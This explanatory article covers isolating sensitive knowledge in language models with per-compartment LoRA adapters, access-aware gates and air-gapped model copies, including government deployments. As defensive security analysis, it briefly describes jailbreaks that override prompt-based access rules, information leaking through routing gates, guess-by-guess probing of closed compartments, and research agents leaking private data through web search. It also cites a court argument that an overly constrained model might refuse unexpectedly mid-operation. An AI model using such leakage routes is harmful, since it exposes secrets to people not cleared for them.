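# Separate adapters and model copies for isolating sensitive knowledge

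## Compartments, model weights and adapters

A large language model learns from text by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, and all its later answers depend on them. An organisation can train a model on internal documents, such as source code, case files and research notes, to help with internal work. But hardly any organisation lets all its members read all its documents. Separate adapters and separate model copies preserve these access restrictions by putting each body of secrets into its own set of weights. Only people entitled to those secrets get answers from that set. Companies, governments and AI laboratories can all use this approach, though governments have the most explicit rules about who may know what.

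### Levels, compartments and need-to-know

The United States classifies information by the damage to national security that officials expect its disclosure to cause. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), information is Confidential if they expect damage, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. A Top Secret clearance does not give a person access to everything at that level. The order requires that an agency has found the person eligible, that the person has signed a nondisclosure agreement, and that the person has a need to know, meaning an official has determined that they require the specific information for an authorised government task. The Congressional Research Service's guide *Security Clearance Process* also distinguishes between being eligible for access, which a clearance provides, and having access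 to particular information.

Compartments further divide the secrets within a classification level. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022), a compartment belongs to a control system within a level, such as the one for human intelligence, and is not a rank above Top Secret. It can also have sub-compartments. Two analysts with the same Top Secret clearance may be allowed to read very little of the same compartmented material.

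For language models the compartment matters more than the level. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, use the term "security domain" for a collection of records that require identical credentials, for example all the files that list the same group of permitted readers. That is a compartment in a broad sense, and it fits a hospital's records or a software firm's code as well as an agency's reports. A clearance, in the same broad sense, is a user's right to reach one or more compartments. (Government usage keeps eligibility and need-to-know apart; here the one word covers both.)

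The American order also applies classification to information rather than to the document that contains it. Anyone who paraphrases classified material must carry its markings into the new text, and must list the sources if there are several. Officials may classify a compilation of harmless items if the combination reveals something that no single item did. Both rules require someone who can tell which sources went into a text, and nobody can routinely do that for the output of a model trained on everything.

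### What training does to file permissions

A file server enforces these divisions whenever someone tries to read a file. It checks the user's credentials against the file's access list, then sends the file or refuses. A training program has to read all the files, so it runs with permission for all of them. Each batch of text adjusts the weights slightly to predict that text better, and the next batch adjusts many of the same weights again. The trained model is a single set of weights, with no access list for any part of it. An administrator can only allow or deny access to the whole model, and the permissions on the original files no longer protect anything the model can reproduce from them.

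Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* that any part of the training data can affect a model's output. Their example is a company that wants a code-completion model. Training it on every repository may reveal code to engineers who have no permission to open it, while training it only on repositories that everybody may read makes the suggestions worse. To measure the loss in quality, they tested GPT-2, an early language model, on text from 50 Reddit communities. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, was consistently higher without the extra training than with it. A current model would start out far better than GPT-2, but public text cannot supply facts that exist only in private files.

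Intelligence officers see the same dilemma with higher stakes. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), a Fortune article, quotes Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs a data company. Raymond imagines an assistant trained on all the agency's files. An Iraq analyst, who should not see covert reports on Chinese military technology, could ask it for the real names of the agency's sources in some Asian county. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, calls this "kind of a Catch-22", since an assistant given too little information cannot do its job.

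Operators can put standing instructions ahead of each query telling the model who may hear what, and Jayaraman and colleagues grant that this curbs some leakage. However, users can override such instructions with cleverly written inputs, known as jailbreaks. *PermDoRA* (2026) objects more generally that controls on the prompt, or on the choice of documents, leave the learned representations as mixed as before. Differential privacy is a training method that adds noise so that the result barely depends on any given record. Tiwari and colleagues point out that it limits what every user can gain from the protected data, including users with clearance.

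### A laboratory with four secrets

Suppose an AI laboratory has four secret projects, each of which is a compartment. The training-data project holds the sources, filters and proportions of the data mix. The training-method project has a recipe that gets more capability out of each unit of computing. The architecture project is designing a new kind of network, and the chip project is designing the processor to run it. A data researcher is cleared for training data only, and a training engineer for data and method. A hardware designer is cleared for chips and architecture, because the processor has to suit the network. The research director is cleared for all four. The laboratory also runs research agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out experiments with little supervision. They need clearances too, since an agent that tests data mixtures does not need access to the chip designs.

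The laboratory is invented, but real AI companies have used similar practices. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the company restricted knowledge of each "compute multiplier", an innovation that makes training more efficient, to the people who needed it. Only a very small number of people could then leak all the secrets, though a larger number could leak one. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI used a practice called "tenting" to isolate the code, data and even conversations of projects such as the o1 model.

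The value of such secrets is debatable. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research institute RAND, cite evidence that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, doubts that the companies have much "secret sauce", because models with public weights follow them so closely. But Buck is mostly asking what an outside safety researcher misses, and a secret of very little use to that researcher can still be very valuable to a competitor.

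The RAND report also describes a case much like the invented laboratory's. A data researcher needs to know how the data mix affects the efficiency of a secret training recipe. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. With formal compartments, someone cleared for the recipe writes a summary of the effect that omits the recipe itself, and sends it through a logged channel. At the strictest of the report's five security levels, two cleared researchers prepare the summary, a security officer reviews it, and it is transferred on removable media under a two-person rule.

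If both teams share one assistant fine-tuned on both teams' notes, the data researcher can type the question into it and may get the recipe back. The security officer is still at the desk, but the researcher no longer has to go through them to get an answer.

### Frozen weights and the LoRA update

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text by training on a very large body of general text. This stage takes most of the computation and produces the base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specialized collection. Ordinary fine-tuning can change any weight in the model, so what the model learns from the secret files is stored in the same matrices as its knowledge of grammar and arithmetic.

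The alternative is to freeze the base. Training then leaves every pretrained weight at its old value and adjusts only a small set of extra parameters, the adapter. The commonest kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which *SEQR* (2025), a paper on choosing among adapters, credits to Hu and colleagues in 2022. For a single weight matrix the update is

W = W₀ + BA

where W₀ is the frozen matrix, with d rows and d columns in the simplest case. B is tall and thin, with d rows and r columns, and A is short and wide, with r rows and d columns. The number r is the rank, and it is much smaller than d. When a vector x arrives, the layer computes W₀x + B(Ax). A squeezes the d numbers of x into r numbers, B spreads those back out into d, and the layer adds the result to what the base would have produced anyway. Training usually starts with B at zero, so that at first the adapter changes nothing.

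If d = 4096 and r = 16, W₀ has 4096 × 4096 weights, about 16.8 million. A and B have 16 × 4096 = 65,536 parameters each, so the adapter has 131,072, or 0.8% of the matrix it modifies. For a square matrix, the ratio is always 2r/d, here 1/128. But BA can change the layer's output along at most 16 independent directions out of 4096, so a compartment with a lot of material may need a higher rank.

For keeping secrets, though, the saving matters less than the fact that LoRA adds BA to the pretrained weights. Training on the secret data changed only B and A, so if the server leaves BA out, the layer is exactly the pretrained layer again. The laboratory can therefore keep one base model and four adapters, and add the chip adapter when the hardware designer asks a question but not when the data researcher does. LoRA attaches a pair to each of the model's many matrices that the developer selects,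 but the full set is still a small file, which makes it quick to load and easy to steal.

In Jayaraman and colleagues' design, a system outside the model authenticates the user, looks up which compartments the user may access, and attaches that list to each query. The list determines which adapters run, and the user cannot edit it. This restores the file server's access check but applies it to parameters instead of files. The goal is noninterference, meaning that data a user may not see has no effect on the output that user gets. This requires that the base model contain none of the secrets, because it runs for every user.

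### Threats

The most obvious threat is a user who asks about information they aren't cleared to see. The data researcher, whether curious or paid by someone else, can keep rephrasing questions to the assistant about the training recipe. Adapters work best against this threat because the weights that hold the recipe aren't used to produce the answer, so a jailbreak can't reveal the recipe.

A login check does not stop an insider who copies files. An engineer with access to storage could copy the method adapter and run it at home with a copy of the same base model. Amodei said in 2023 that if everyone at a thousand-person company knows every secret, "I guarantee you have a leaker", and a spy too. Compartments limit the damage such people can do but don't prevent it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend separate encryption keys for each compartment at their higher security levels, so that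 someone with full control of one team's servers learns nothing about another team's work. Adapters could be encrypted the same way, but much of that protection is lost if one server keeps all four in memory to serve different users.

Mistakes can expose sensitive knowledge even without an attacker. The design of Jayaraman and colleagues relies on a table that maps compartments to adapters. The system uses this table during training, to decide which adapter each example will update, and again when a query arrives. A wrong entry can expose a whole compartment. A misfiled document is harder to notice. If a recipe is filed among the data team's notes, it ends up in the data adapter, and every later check works as designed. Experts consulted by RAND rated weaknesses in personnel and process as highly feasible openings for attackers at every skill level.

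The remaining threat is that a cleared user or agent receives secret material, as intended, and then puts it into a report, a code comment or a web search. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung and Pardinas, 2026) tested research agents that combine private documents with outside tools such as web search, and found that they frequently leaked private information. The risk is that an outside query reveals it. Separate adapters do not help with this, because the user or agent was entitled to the material. A cap on the volume of output would not help much either, since some of these secrets are, as Amodei remarked, "a one line equation".

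### Where the secrets can sit

Designers keep a compartment's knowledge in one of five places. Some give each compartment its own adapter on a shared frozen base, as in AdapterSwap, which *SEQR* describes as splitting data into separate groups of parameters. Others give each compartment a complete copy of the model, trained and run separately. Others keep all the knowledge in one model and train it to answer from a compartment only when the query comes with the right credential, as in SudoLM, which *Permit* (2026) cites. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) builds removable modules into the model during pretraining, to get the equivalent of many separately filtered models from a single training run. The firms in German's article, which sell to American defence and intelligence agencies, keep the secrets in documents, never train on them, and retrieve the ones a user may read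 when the query arrives.

Real systems can combine these approaches. For example, *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) uses a key-controlled gate to load, for each request, either an adapter trained on the raw text or one trained on a version with the private details masked or replaced.

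## One adapter for each compartment

The main argument for separate adapters is that a jailbreak cannot reach parameters the server hasn't loaded, so the operator doesn't have to rely on the model to follow an instruction to withhold information. Ordinary server code controls which adapters are loaded, and security engineers have long experience writing and checking such code.

Adapters also work when clearances overlap. Tiwari and colleagues point out that an organisation with m compartments could need up to 2^m fine-tuned models if it trained one for every combination of access rights. The laboratory with four secrets could need up to 16, and an organisation with 50 could need more than a quadrillion. With adapters, an organisation trains one small set of parameters per compartment and runs one base model for everybody.

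### From stored files to an answer

*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) first divides the documents by access category, then splits each category into pieces that suit the available computing power. A large compartment may therefore have several adapters, all with the same access rule. In the paper's example, a cardiologist and a finance officer at a hospital both ask what the average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist has access to the adapters for appointment notes and patient records, so the answer draws on what patients paid. The finance officer has access to the ones for payroll and supplies, and gets the hospital's own costs.

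Next, the operator trains one adapter on each part independently, always starting from the same frozen base. The laboratory could therefore add a fifth project without changing the first four adapters. Tiwari and colleagues' algorithm carries out this stage as a loop with a single instruction, eⱼ = train(dⱼ), where dⱼ is the data of compartment j and eⱼ is the resulting "expert", their word for the separate parameters.

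The login system attaches the user's list of permitted compartments to each query before it reaches the server, which excludes the adapters for all other compartments. The gate then compares the query with the remaining adapters and chooses one or a few to run on top of the base model.

Removing the forbidden adapters before the gate chooses helps hide which subjects the closed compartments cover. If the gate picked the best three adapters from the full set and the server then dropped the forbidden ones, a user who asked about a forbidden subject would get an answer from fewer adapters, or from none. The drop in quality would suggest that some closed compartment covers the subject.

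### Why the gate needs access rules of its own

Many large language models are mixtures of experts, in which a gate sends each piece of text to a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. Developers normally train the gate on all the data, along with the rest of the model. Tiwari and colleagues rule this out when some of the data is secret, because information can leak through the choice of experts even if every expert that runs is permitted.

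Suppose the invented laboratory has trained its gate on all four projects, and the chip files often mention the code name Heron. The gate has learned to send sentences about Heron to the chip adapter. The training engineer, who is cleared for data and method, types such a sentence. The server blocks the chip adapter, but the gate still has to weight the data and method adapters, and it may weight them differently for "Heron" than for a word that wasn't in its training data. By comparing the answers, the engineer might learn that Heron is the name of something, even though the chip adapter never ran.

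Tiwari and colleagues wrote three gates that avoid training on the pooled data. The simplest relies on the user to say which compartment the work belongs to, and looks up which permitted experts did best on held-out text from that compartment. If the user names a forbidden compartment, it returns an error. The gate called gate-pairwise needs no label. Before any query arrives, the operator runs each compartment's text through BERT, an older public model that turns text into vectors, and averages the results into one vector of 768 numbers per compartment. When a user writes something, the gate converts the opening stretch of it in the same way. It then measures the cosine similarity φₙ between that vector and the vector of each permitted compartment n, and adjusts the score for size:

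φ′ₙ = φₙ + λSₙ

Sₙ is compartment n's share of all the training samples this user may access, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gate selects the k compartments with the highest adjusted scores. The adjusted score includes size because an expert trained on a lot of text is sometimes the better choice even when its subject is further from the query.

The words "this user may access" are easy to overlook, but they can change which adapter the system selects. Suppose the training engineer's text has a similarity of 0.62 with the data compartment, which holds 1,000 samples, and 0.58 with the method compartment, which holds 9,000. With λ at 0.4, the default value Tiwari and colleagues used, the adjusted scores are 0.62 + 0.04 = 0.66 and 0.58 + 0.36 = 0.94, so the system selects the method adapter. Now suppose a programmer mistakenly computes the shares over the whole laboratory, where the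 chip project alone has 90,000 samples. (This example omits the architecture project for simplicity.) The scores become 0.624 and 0.616, so the system selects the data adapter instead, only because of the size of a compartment the engineer may not access.

The third gate, gate-cluster, saves time by grouping similar compartments in advance and searching only the nearest group. For every query, it recomputes the centre of each group from the permitted compartments alone. But it forms the groups using the vectors of all compartments, including forbidden ones. A change in a forbidden compartment could in principle move a permitted one into a different group and so alter an answer, which is hard to reconcile with strict noninterference. An operator who wants the full guarantee would do better with gate-pairwise, which was also somewhat more accurate.

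### What the 2024 systems showed

Both systems from 2024 used models that are now several generations old, and their figures are useful mainly as evidence about the mechanism.

Tiwari and colleagues gave each of the 50 Reddit communities its own expert on top of GPT-2. They tried five kinds of expert, from a full copy of the model with 117 million trainable parameters down to an adapter with 14.1 million, and chose the adapter because it did almost as well. This older type of adapter is a small block of extra layers rather than a LoRA update, but removing it also restores the base model. They then drew 500 random access policies and measured perplexity on text from all 50 communities. Perplexity was on average 11.5% lower than the base model's with one community accessible, and about 38% lower with all 50. A single GPT-2 fine-tuned on everything, with no access control, lowered perplexity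 by 48%, so keeping the communities separate reduced the gain by about ten points.

They repeated the exercise with OPT, a language model from Meta, and 79 code repositories in five programming languages. Perplexity fell by between 44% and 62% when every repository was accessible, compared with roughly 75% for the insecure model. Code is perhaps the more relevant test, since the company's dilemma was about code.

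The reported slowdown was at most 1.9%, with 500 tokens taking 10.6 seconds to generate instead of 10.4. The system achieved this by running three experts at once on three processors, so it used about three times the hardware. Each processor also needed up to 13% more memory than the baseline. The speed and accuracy figures come from different settings. The gate sampled 100 tokens of the user's text in the speed test, but 10,000 by default in the accuracy tests. Most questions to an assistant are much shorter than 10,000 tokens.

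Another of their results makes the 38% harder to interpret. Tiwari and colleagues withheld the expert for the community that a test text came from and let the other experts handle it. With enough of these available, the best improvement was only 8% smaller on Reddit and 4% smaller on Python code. They see this as good news, because a user without the ideal expert still gets useful help. But it also means that much of the gain came from learning how people write on Reddit or how a Python repository usually looks, which any neighbouring expert can supply. Lower perplexity from learning such patterns is poor evidence that an adapter has stored the facts an organisation wants to guard.

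*AdapterSwap* comes closer to testing that. Fleshman and colleagues took pages from 21 websites, treated each site as a compartment, and trained a LoRA adapter for each with ten passes through the data. To test whether a model had memorized a document, they gave it the first half and measured perplexity on the second. They did this once with every adapter available and once without the adapter for the document's site, so the system had to use the best of the others. They ran the test on four base models of about seven billion parameters each.

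| Base model | Perplexity, all adapters available | Perplexity, right adapter withheld | How often the gate found the right adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 4.2 | 16.1 | 77% |
| Gemma | 3.1 | 68.0 | 69% |
| Llama-2 | 2.4 | 15.2 | 81% |
| Mistral | 1.9 | 28.2 | 75% |

The perplexity of 1.9 with access means that the model was about as uncertain of each next token as if there were two equally likely options. The 28.2 without access corresponds to about 28 options. This shows that an adapter can hold a compartment's text almost word for word, and that Mistral could not reproduce the text when the adapter was withheld. The contrast is much sharper than in the Reddit tests.

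The gap doesn't reliably measure secrecy, because the baseline is another site's adapter, and a badly matched adapter can make the model worse. When Fleshman and colleagues averaged the top three adapters on Gemma, perplexity rose to 1,456, even though the right adapter was among the three 93% of the time. Some of Gemma's 68.0 may likewise come from a travel site's adapter interfering with predictions on a medical article. A comparison with the bare base model would better show what an uncleared user could get.

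*AdapterSwap* also breaks the rule about gates. Its gate converts a query to a vector, projects that vector into fewer dimensions, and finds the adapter whose cluster it most resembles. The designers fitted the projection and the clusters on labelled samples from every compartment. The server removes forbidden adapters from the ranking, but text from their compartments has already influenced the projection used to rank the rest. William Fleshman, *AdapterSwap*'s lead author, has since taken the stricter view in *SEQR*, where he and Benjamin Van Durme write that supervised training of a gate across protected compartments "is not an option" when security is strict.

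### Choosing by the size of an adapter's response

*SEQR* replaces the trained gate with a comparison of the adapters' outputs. The vector BAx that an adapter adds to a layer's output tends to be longer when the input resembles the text the adapter was trained on. *SEQR* can therefore pick the adapter with the greatest length ‖BᵢAx‖, without training on data from two compartments together.

Computing that length for a thousand adapters at every layer would be slow, so *SEQR* reduces the computation in two steps. All the adapters share one matrix A, which the developers fill with random numbers and never train, so z = Ax needs computing only once. The developers then factor each Bᵢ into QᵢRᵢ, where the columns of Qᵢ are perpendicular and have unit length. Multiplying by Qᵢ doesn't change a vector's length, so ‖BᵢAx‖ = ‖Rᵢz‖, and Rᵢ is only r by r. For a thousand adapters of rank 8 on a layer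 4,096 wide, choosing an adapter takes about 64,000 arithmetic operations instead of 66 million.

The shared matrix A doesn't weaken the separation, because its numbers are random and untrained and so hold no secrets. If A had been trained on several compartments, it could carry information between them. In Fleshman and Van Durme's tests, adapters with the shared matrix were about as accurate as adapters that each trained their own. However, the response lengths became hard to compare, since some adapters gave large values to every input. Fleshman and Van Durme corrected for this by rescaling each adapter's score using the mean and spread of its scores on its own training data, which requires no pooled data.

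### Activate: one user, one compartment, one adapter

Jayaraman and colleagues begin with a simpler design called Activate. It assumes that each user can access at most one compartment, so it needs no gate. Each compartment maps to exactly one LoRA adapter. Each training batch comes from a single compartment, because a mixed batch would train one compartment's adapter on another compartment's text. At query time, the system activates the user's adapter.

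Jayaraman and colleagues tested this on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using five public datasets, each divided into three to ten compartments. The datasets included short factual questions (SimpleQA), news stories (RCV1), difficult science questions (GPQA) and questions about biomedical papers (PubMedQA). For the basic check, they asked the model the same questions twice, once with the right adapter and once with another compartment's. On SimpleQA, the score for word-for-word correct answers differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because SimpleQA asks for particular facts, this is better evidence than perplexity that the adapters had stored facts and that the wrong adapter could not supply them. They also tried stating the access rules in the prompt instead, but found this ineffective.

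On PubMedQA the difference was close to zero, even though no secret had leaked. Jayaraman and colleagues had used an algorithm to group similar questions into ten compartments, and the compartments were so alike that any adapter worked about equally well on them. Real organisations have compartments like this too. Two separated project teams may do nearly the same work, and an auditor then can't tell from answer quality whether their information is still isolated. More sensitive tests can detect this, as the researchers' membership inference audit showed.

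The assumption of one compartment per user is very restrictive. Of the four people at the invented laboratory, only the data researcher fits it. Activate can switch on several adapters and average their contributions, but Jayaraman and colleagues found that quality collapsed when more than two were active.

### AC-LoRA: similarity and permission together

*AC-LoRA* (Lazier, Dhar and colleagues, 2025) is a full prototype of a corporate assistant, which has to serve people with different permissions. It trains a separate LoRA adapter for each permissioned dataset and keeps a vector for every document in one searchable store. Each vector is labeled with the adapter its document helped to train.

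A query first becomes a vector. In *AC-LoRA*, the search then leaves out every document whose label is not on the user's list of permissions, and returns the k documents most similar to the query. If several come from the same dataset, the system averages their similarity scores into one score for that adapter, and it drops any adapter whose score is below a threshold. The remaining scores s₁, s₂ and so on become weights:

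wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

and each adapted layer outputs W₀x + Σᵢ wᵢBᵢAᵢx. So the same similarity score decides which adapters run and how much each contributes, and nobody has to train a gate. The weights are rather even. Two adapters with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 get 55% and 45%, unless the developer multiplies the scores by some factor first. Most of the selecting must therefore happen earlier, at the search and the threshold.

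Lazier and colleagues evaluated the prototype on FlanV2, a large collection of language tasks, and RepLiQA, a set of questions about human-written documents. Those documents describe invented events and places, so the answers could not have been in a model's pretraining data. *AC-LoRA* matched or beat the leading methods for mixing LoRA adapters, including methods that train a gate and do not guarantee isolation. The same procedure also worked for image generation. If those results hold for larger collections, an organisation loses little or no quality by choosing adapters without a trained gate.

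An optional feature weakens the isolation by searching the whole store regardless of permissions. If the best match is off limits, the system hints to the user that more relevant material may exist. This helps employees in an ordinary company, who can then ask for access, but it leaks information about compartmented secrets. The data researcher could type one guess after another about the training recipe, and each response would show whether some closed compartment had documents close to the guess, without the adapter that holds the recipe ever loading. An operator with serious secrets should leave this feature out.

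### From prototype to production

*Secure LLM inference*, by Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues and published by IBM, is the most complete description of how to install such a system. It describes an addition to llm-d, an open-source project for serving language models across many machines. A gateway checks the user's login token, and a policy engine compares the user's role, department and clearance with the organisation's rules. If the rules allow it, the gateway picks the adapter that best matches the meaning of the query and forwards it to a server with that adapter loaded. In the paper's example, an engineer who asks for database code for a customer-service platform gets snippets from the company's own repository, while a contractor who asks for the same thing gets general programming advice from the base model.

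They call the software "production-ready", but name no organisation that runs it. *AC-LoRA* is a prototype, and the other designs are research experiments. Companies don't usually disclose how they protect sensitive information, so some may use separate adapters this way without saying so. But there is no public record of how well the approach works over years of staff changes, misfiled documents and hurried exceptions to the access rules.

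Venkatesh and colleagues also want the assistant to give graded answers, which their mechanism alone can't provide. When asked about next quarter's products, the assistant should give a partner the release dates, a contractor the code-freeze date for one feature, and an executive the detailed roadmap. But a server can only load a whole adapter or leave it out. To get graded answers, someone has to prepare an edited version of the data for each grade and train an adapter on each version. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* does this for personal data, with different adapters for full disclosure, partial redaction and disclosure under differential privacy. The number of adapters then grows with the number of grades as well as the number of subjects, which is the basis for the criticism in *Permit* that fixed partitions scale poorly. Similarly, Tiwari and colleagues concede that if millions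 of users each had a private compartment, training an adapter for each could be prohibitively expensive.

### Public text in place of secrets

Researchers can't publish experiments on real secrets, so they use public text as a stand-in. Fleshman and colleagues used websites such as *Wired* and *Lonely Planet* as compartments, while Jayaraman and colleagues used well-known question sets and news archives. The base models' pretraining data contained so much public text that it may well have included some of the same pages. A model without the right adapter may therefore still answer from its pretraining, and the tests would then understate how much an adapter adds. With real secrets, the gap between cleared and uncleared users could be wider.

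Two of the experiments largely avoid this. Tiwari and colleagues' Reddit comments date from August 2021 to August 2022, well after GPT-2 was released, so the base model cannot have seen them. RepLiQA's documents are invented, and they resemble private files about as closely as a public dataset can. Both experiments gave favourable results, so the benefits reported elsewhere are unlikely to come only from text the base model had already seen.

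Experiments with public stand-ins also don't test whether the base model is free of secrets, as the design requires. This hardly matters in an experiment with websites. But at an AI laboratory that trains its own base models, staff may have copied parts of the method project's notes into a general collection of training documents months before anyone drew up the compartments. The adapters would then work as designed, but the data researcher could still get the recipe from the base model.

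A capable base model may also work out a secret that was never in its training data. If the laboratory's recipe combines three published techniques, a researcher who asks the base model, with no adapter loaded, how to train more efficiently may get something close to it. Leaving out the method adapter ensures that the method files did not influence the answer, but it cannot stop the model from combining the published techniques itself. The easier a secret is to rediscover from public work, the less an adapter can protect it.

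## Separate model copies on separate networks

A system of separate adapters still serves all users on shared equipment. The older and blunter approach is to give each group of users a complete model on its own computers, which are not connected to any other group's. A model that has never received a secret, in training or in a query, can reveal it only by working it out from other information.

### The case for full separation

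With adapters, a fault in the login system, the adapter table, the gate or the server can leak a secret even if the model behaves perfectly. In March 2023, for example, OpenAI disclosed that a bug in caching software had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. If the invented laboratory had the same bug and all four projects shared a server, the data researcher might see the title of a conversation about the training recipe. With a separate server and network for each project, the researcher could see only titles from the data project.

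An air-gapped network, which has no outside connection, also limits how a cleared user or agent can leak a secret after receiving it. For example, research agents like those Gurung and Pardinas tested cannot leak it through web searches. James Purtilo, a computer scientist quoted in the University of Maryland's *CIA Adopts Microsoft’s Generative AI Model for Sensitive Data Analysis*, calls an air gap "the only way we can envision" intelligence agencies using generative AI.

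Inspectors can check this kind of separation fairly easily, because they can establish which cables leave a building and which disks have entered it. To approve an adapter system, they would have to rule out subtle faults, such as a gate whose choices depend on text from a forbidden compartment. Governments already run separate networks for secret and top secret work, with rules for moving files between them, so a separate model on each network adds fairly little to what their security staff have to manage.

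The isolation has to include the model itself. Breaking Defense (2024) described AI products whose interface ran in a secure government cloud while the model ran in an ordinary commercial one, so everything the user typed left the secure cloud.

### What a separate copy contains

People use "a separate model" for arrangements that differ in what the weights contain. In the simplest, the operator runs an unmodified copy of the commercial model on a classified network. The weights contain nothing classified, and secrets reach the model only in queries and the documents that accompany them.

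An isolated model could still spill data between protected projects if its operator saves conversations in a memory that the projects share, or later trains the model on them. Purtilo worries about such spills because these models "learn from prompting over time", though in an ordinary deployment, answering a question doesn't change the weights. According to German, secure systems often delete questions and answers at the end of each session, which prevents both the sharing and the training.

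A developer can also fine-tune a copy for one customer without using that customer's secrets, perhaps to teach it military vocabulary and paperwork or to make it refuse fewer requests. For example, Anthropic announced a set of models called Claude Gov in June 2025 and said they refused less often when given classified material. Product names don't reliably show whether a developer has fine-tuned a model. The Pentagon describes ChatGPT Mil as "tailored to warfighter needs", which could mean new weights or only a new interface to the standard model.

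If someone trains a copy on the restricted data itself, the weights become a sort of derived document, like a paraphrase of classified material. The whole weight file then needs the same marking as the most sensitive item in its training data. Training an adapter instead of fine-tuning the full model limits that marking to a small file.

### How commercial models reach classified networks

The Defense Department rates cloud services by "impact level", or how sensitive the data they hold can be. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) gives Impact Level 5 as the highest for sensitive but unclassified data. Impact Level 6 covers information up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and Impact Level 7 is for more highly classified work. Users work on separate networks, chiefly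 SIPR for secret information and JWICS for top secret.

AI companies rarely have their own data centres accredited at these levels, so they rely on companies that do. German traces Claude's arrival on classified networks to a 2024 deal in which Amazon Web Services and the software company Palantir supplied the secure cloud and the platform that hosted it. Palantir also built the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to combine intelligence and direct operations. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reports that military analysts used Claude through Maven to analyse intelligence data. In such an arrangement, the platform has to enforce the compartments, because the model reads whatever the platform passes to it.

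The Pentagon then widened its choice of suppliers. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that it gave contracts to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies, not including Anthropic, to put their technology on its classified networks. Oracle joined the list a few hours after the other seven (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists those seven as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and commits all eight companies to deploying at both classified impact levels.

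In September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said the department would put frontier models on SIPR and JWICS and into Special Access Programs, which are secret projects with their own lists of approved people (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). These programs are compartments in the sense used here, so giving each one its own deployment would divide users more finely than giving each classification level its own network.

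Most military users have used these models on GenAI.mil, which handles only unclassified work. The department opened it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. Harper reports that 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel had used it by September, compared with about 80,000 users of generative AI at the start of the administration, when the department had mostly models it had built itself.

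Separation makes AI tools less useful to these users. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports an official's estimate that twenty minutes with Claude at home could accomplish what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing connections, such as access to GenAI.mil from other software or from an email inbox. The estimate comes from one anonymous person and concerns an unclassified system, but an air gap deliberately removes many of the same connections. People who find the secure tool much worse may be tempted to take work elsewhere.

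Similar arrangements exist elsewhere. NATO's communications agency announced a contract with Google in November 2025 for a cloud that runs without an internet connection, and Britain's Ministry of Defence had made an agreement with Google two months earlier. In 2024, researchers in China, including some at the military's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, which they had made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama model to answer military questions. Meta publishes Llama's weights. When a model's weights are published, an army can make a private copy and train it without the developer's help or knowledge.

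### The replacement of Claude

Until 2026 the Pentagon depended on Claude for much of its classified AI work. A dispute over contract terms forced it to change. Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the department insisted on "all lawful purposes". Early in the year the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any supplier can fall behind.

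Courts have disagreed about the designation. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported in August that a federal judge in California had found it to be unlawful retaliation. But the department had also used a second law, and challenges under that law go to the appeals court in Washington. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that this court ruled two to one in September that the designation was reasonable. The majority accepted the argument that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail. An air gap wouldn't remove that risk, because refusals are trained into a model's weights and would remain in a copy on an isolated network.

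Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that the work on Maven had moved months before. The department had planned to finish by the end of August, but the move took longer because Claude was built into so many systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The article summarises a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. A week later, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said Claude had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations, as *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reported. Sankar and Michael both have reasons to describe the change as painless, so the missed deadline is probably better evidence of how hard it was.

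Replacing Claude would have been harder if the Pentagon had trained it on classified documents. As far as is publicly known, Claude had only read them, so its replacement could read the same documents from the first day. Knowledge trained into Claude's weights would have been lost with it, and the department would have had to train the new model on the original files. Adapters have the same weakness, since an adapter trained on one base model doesn't work on another.

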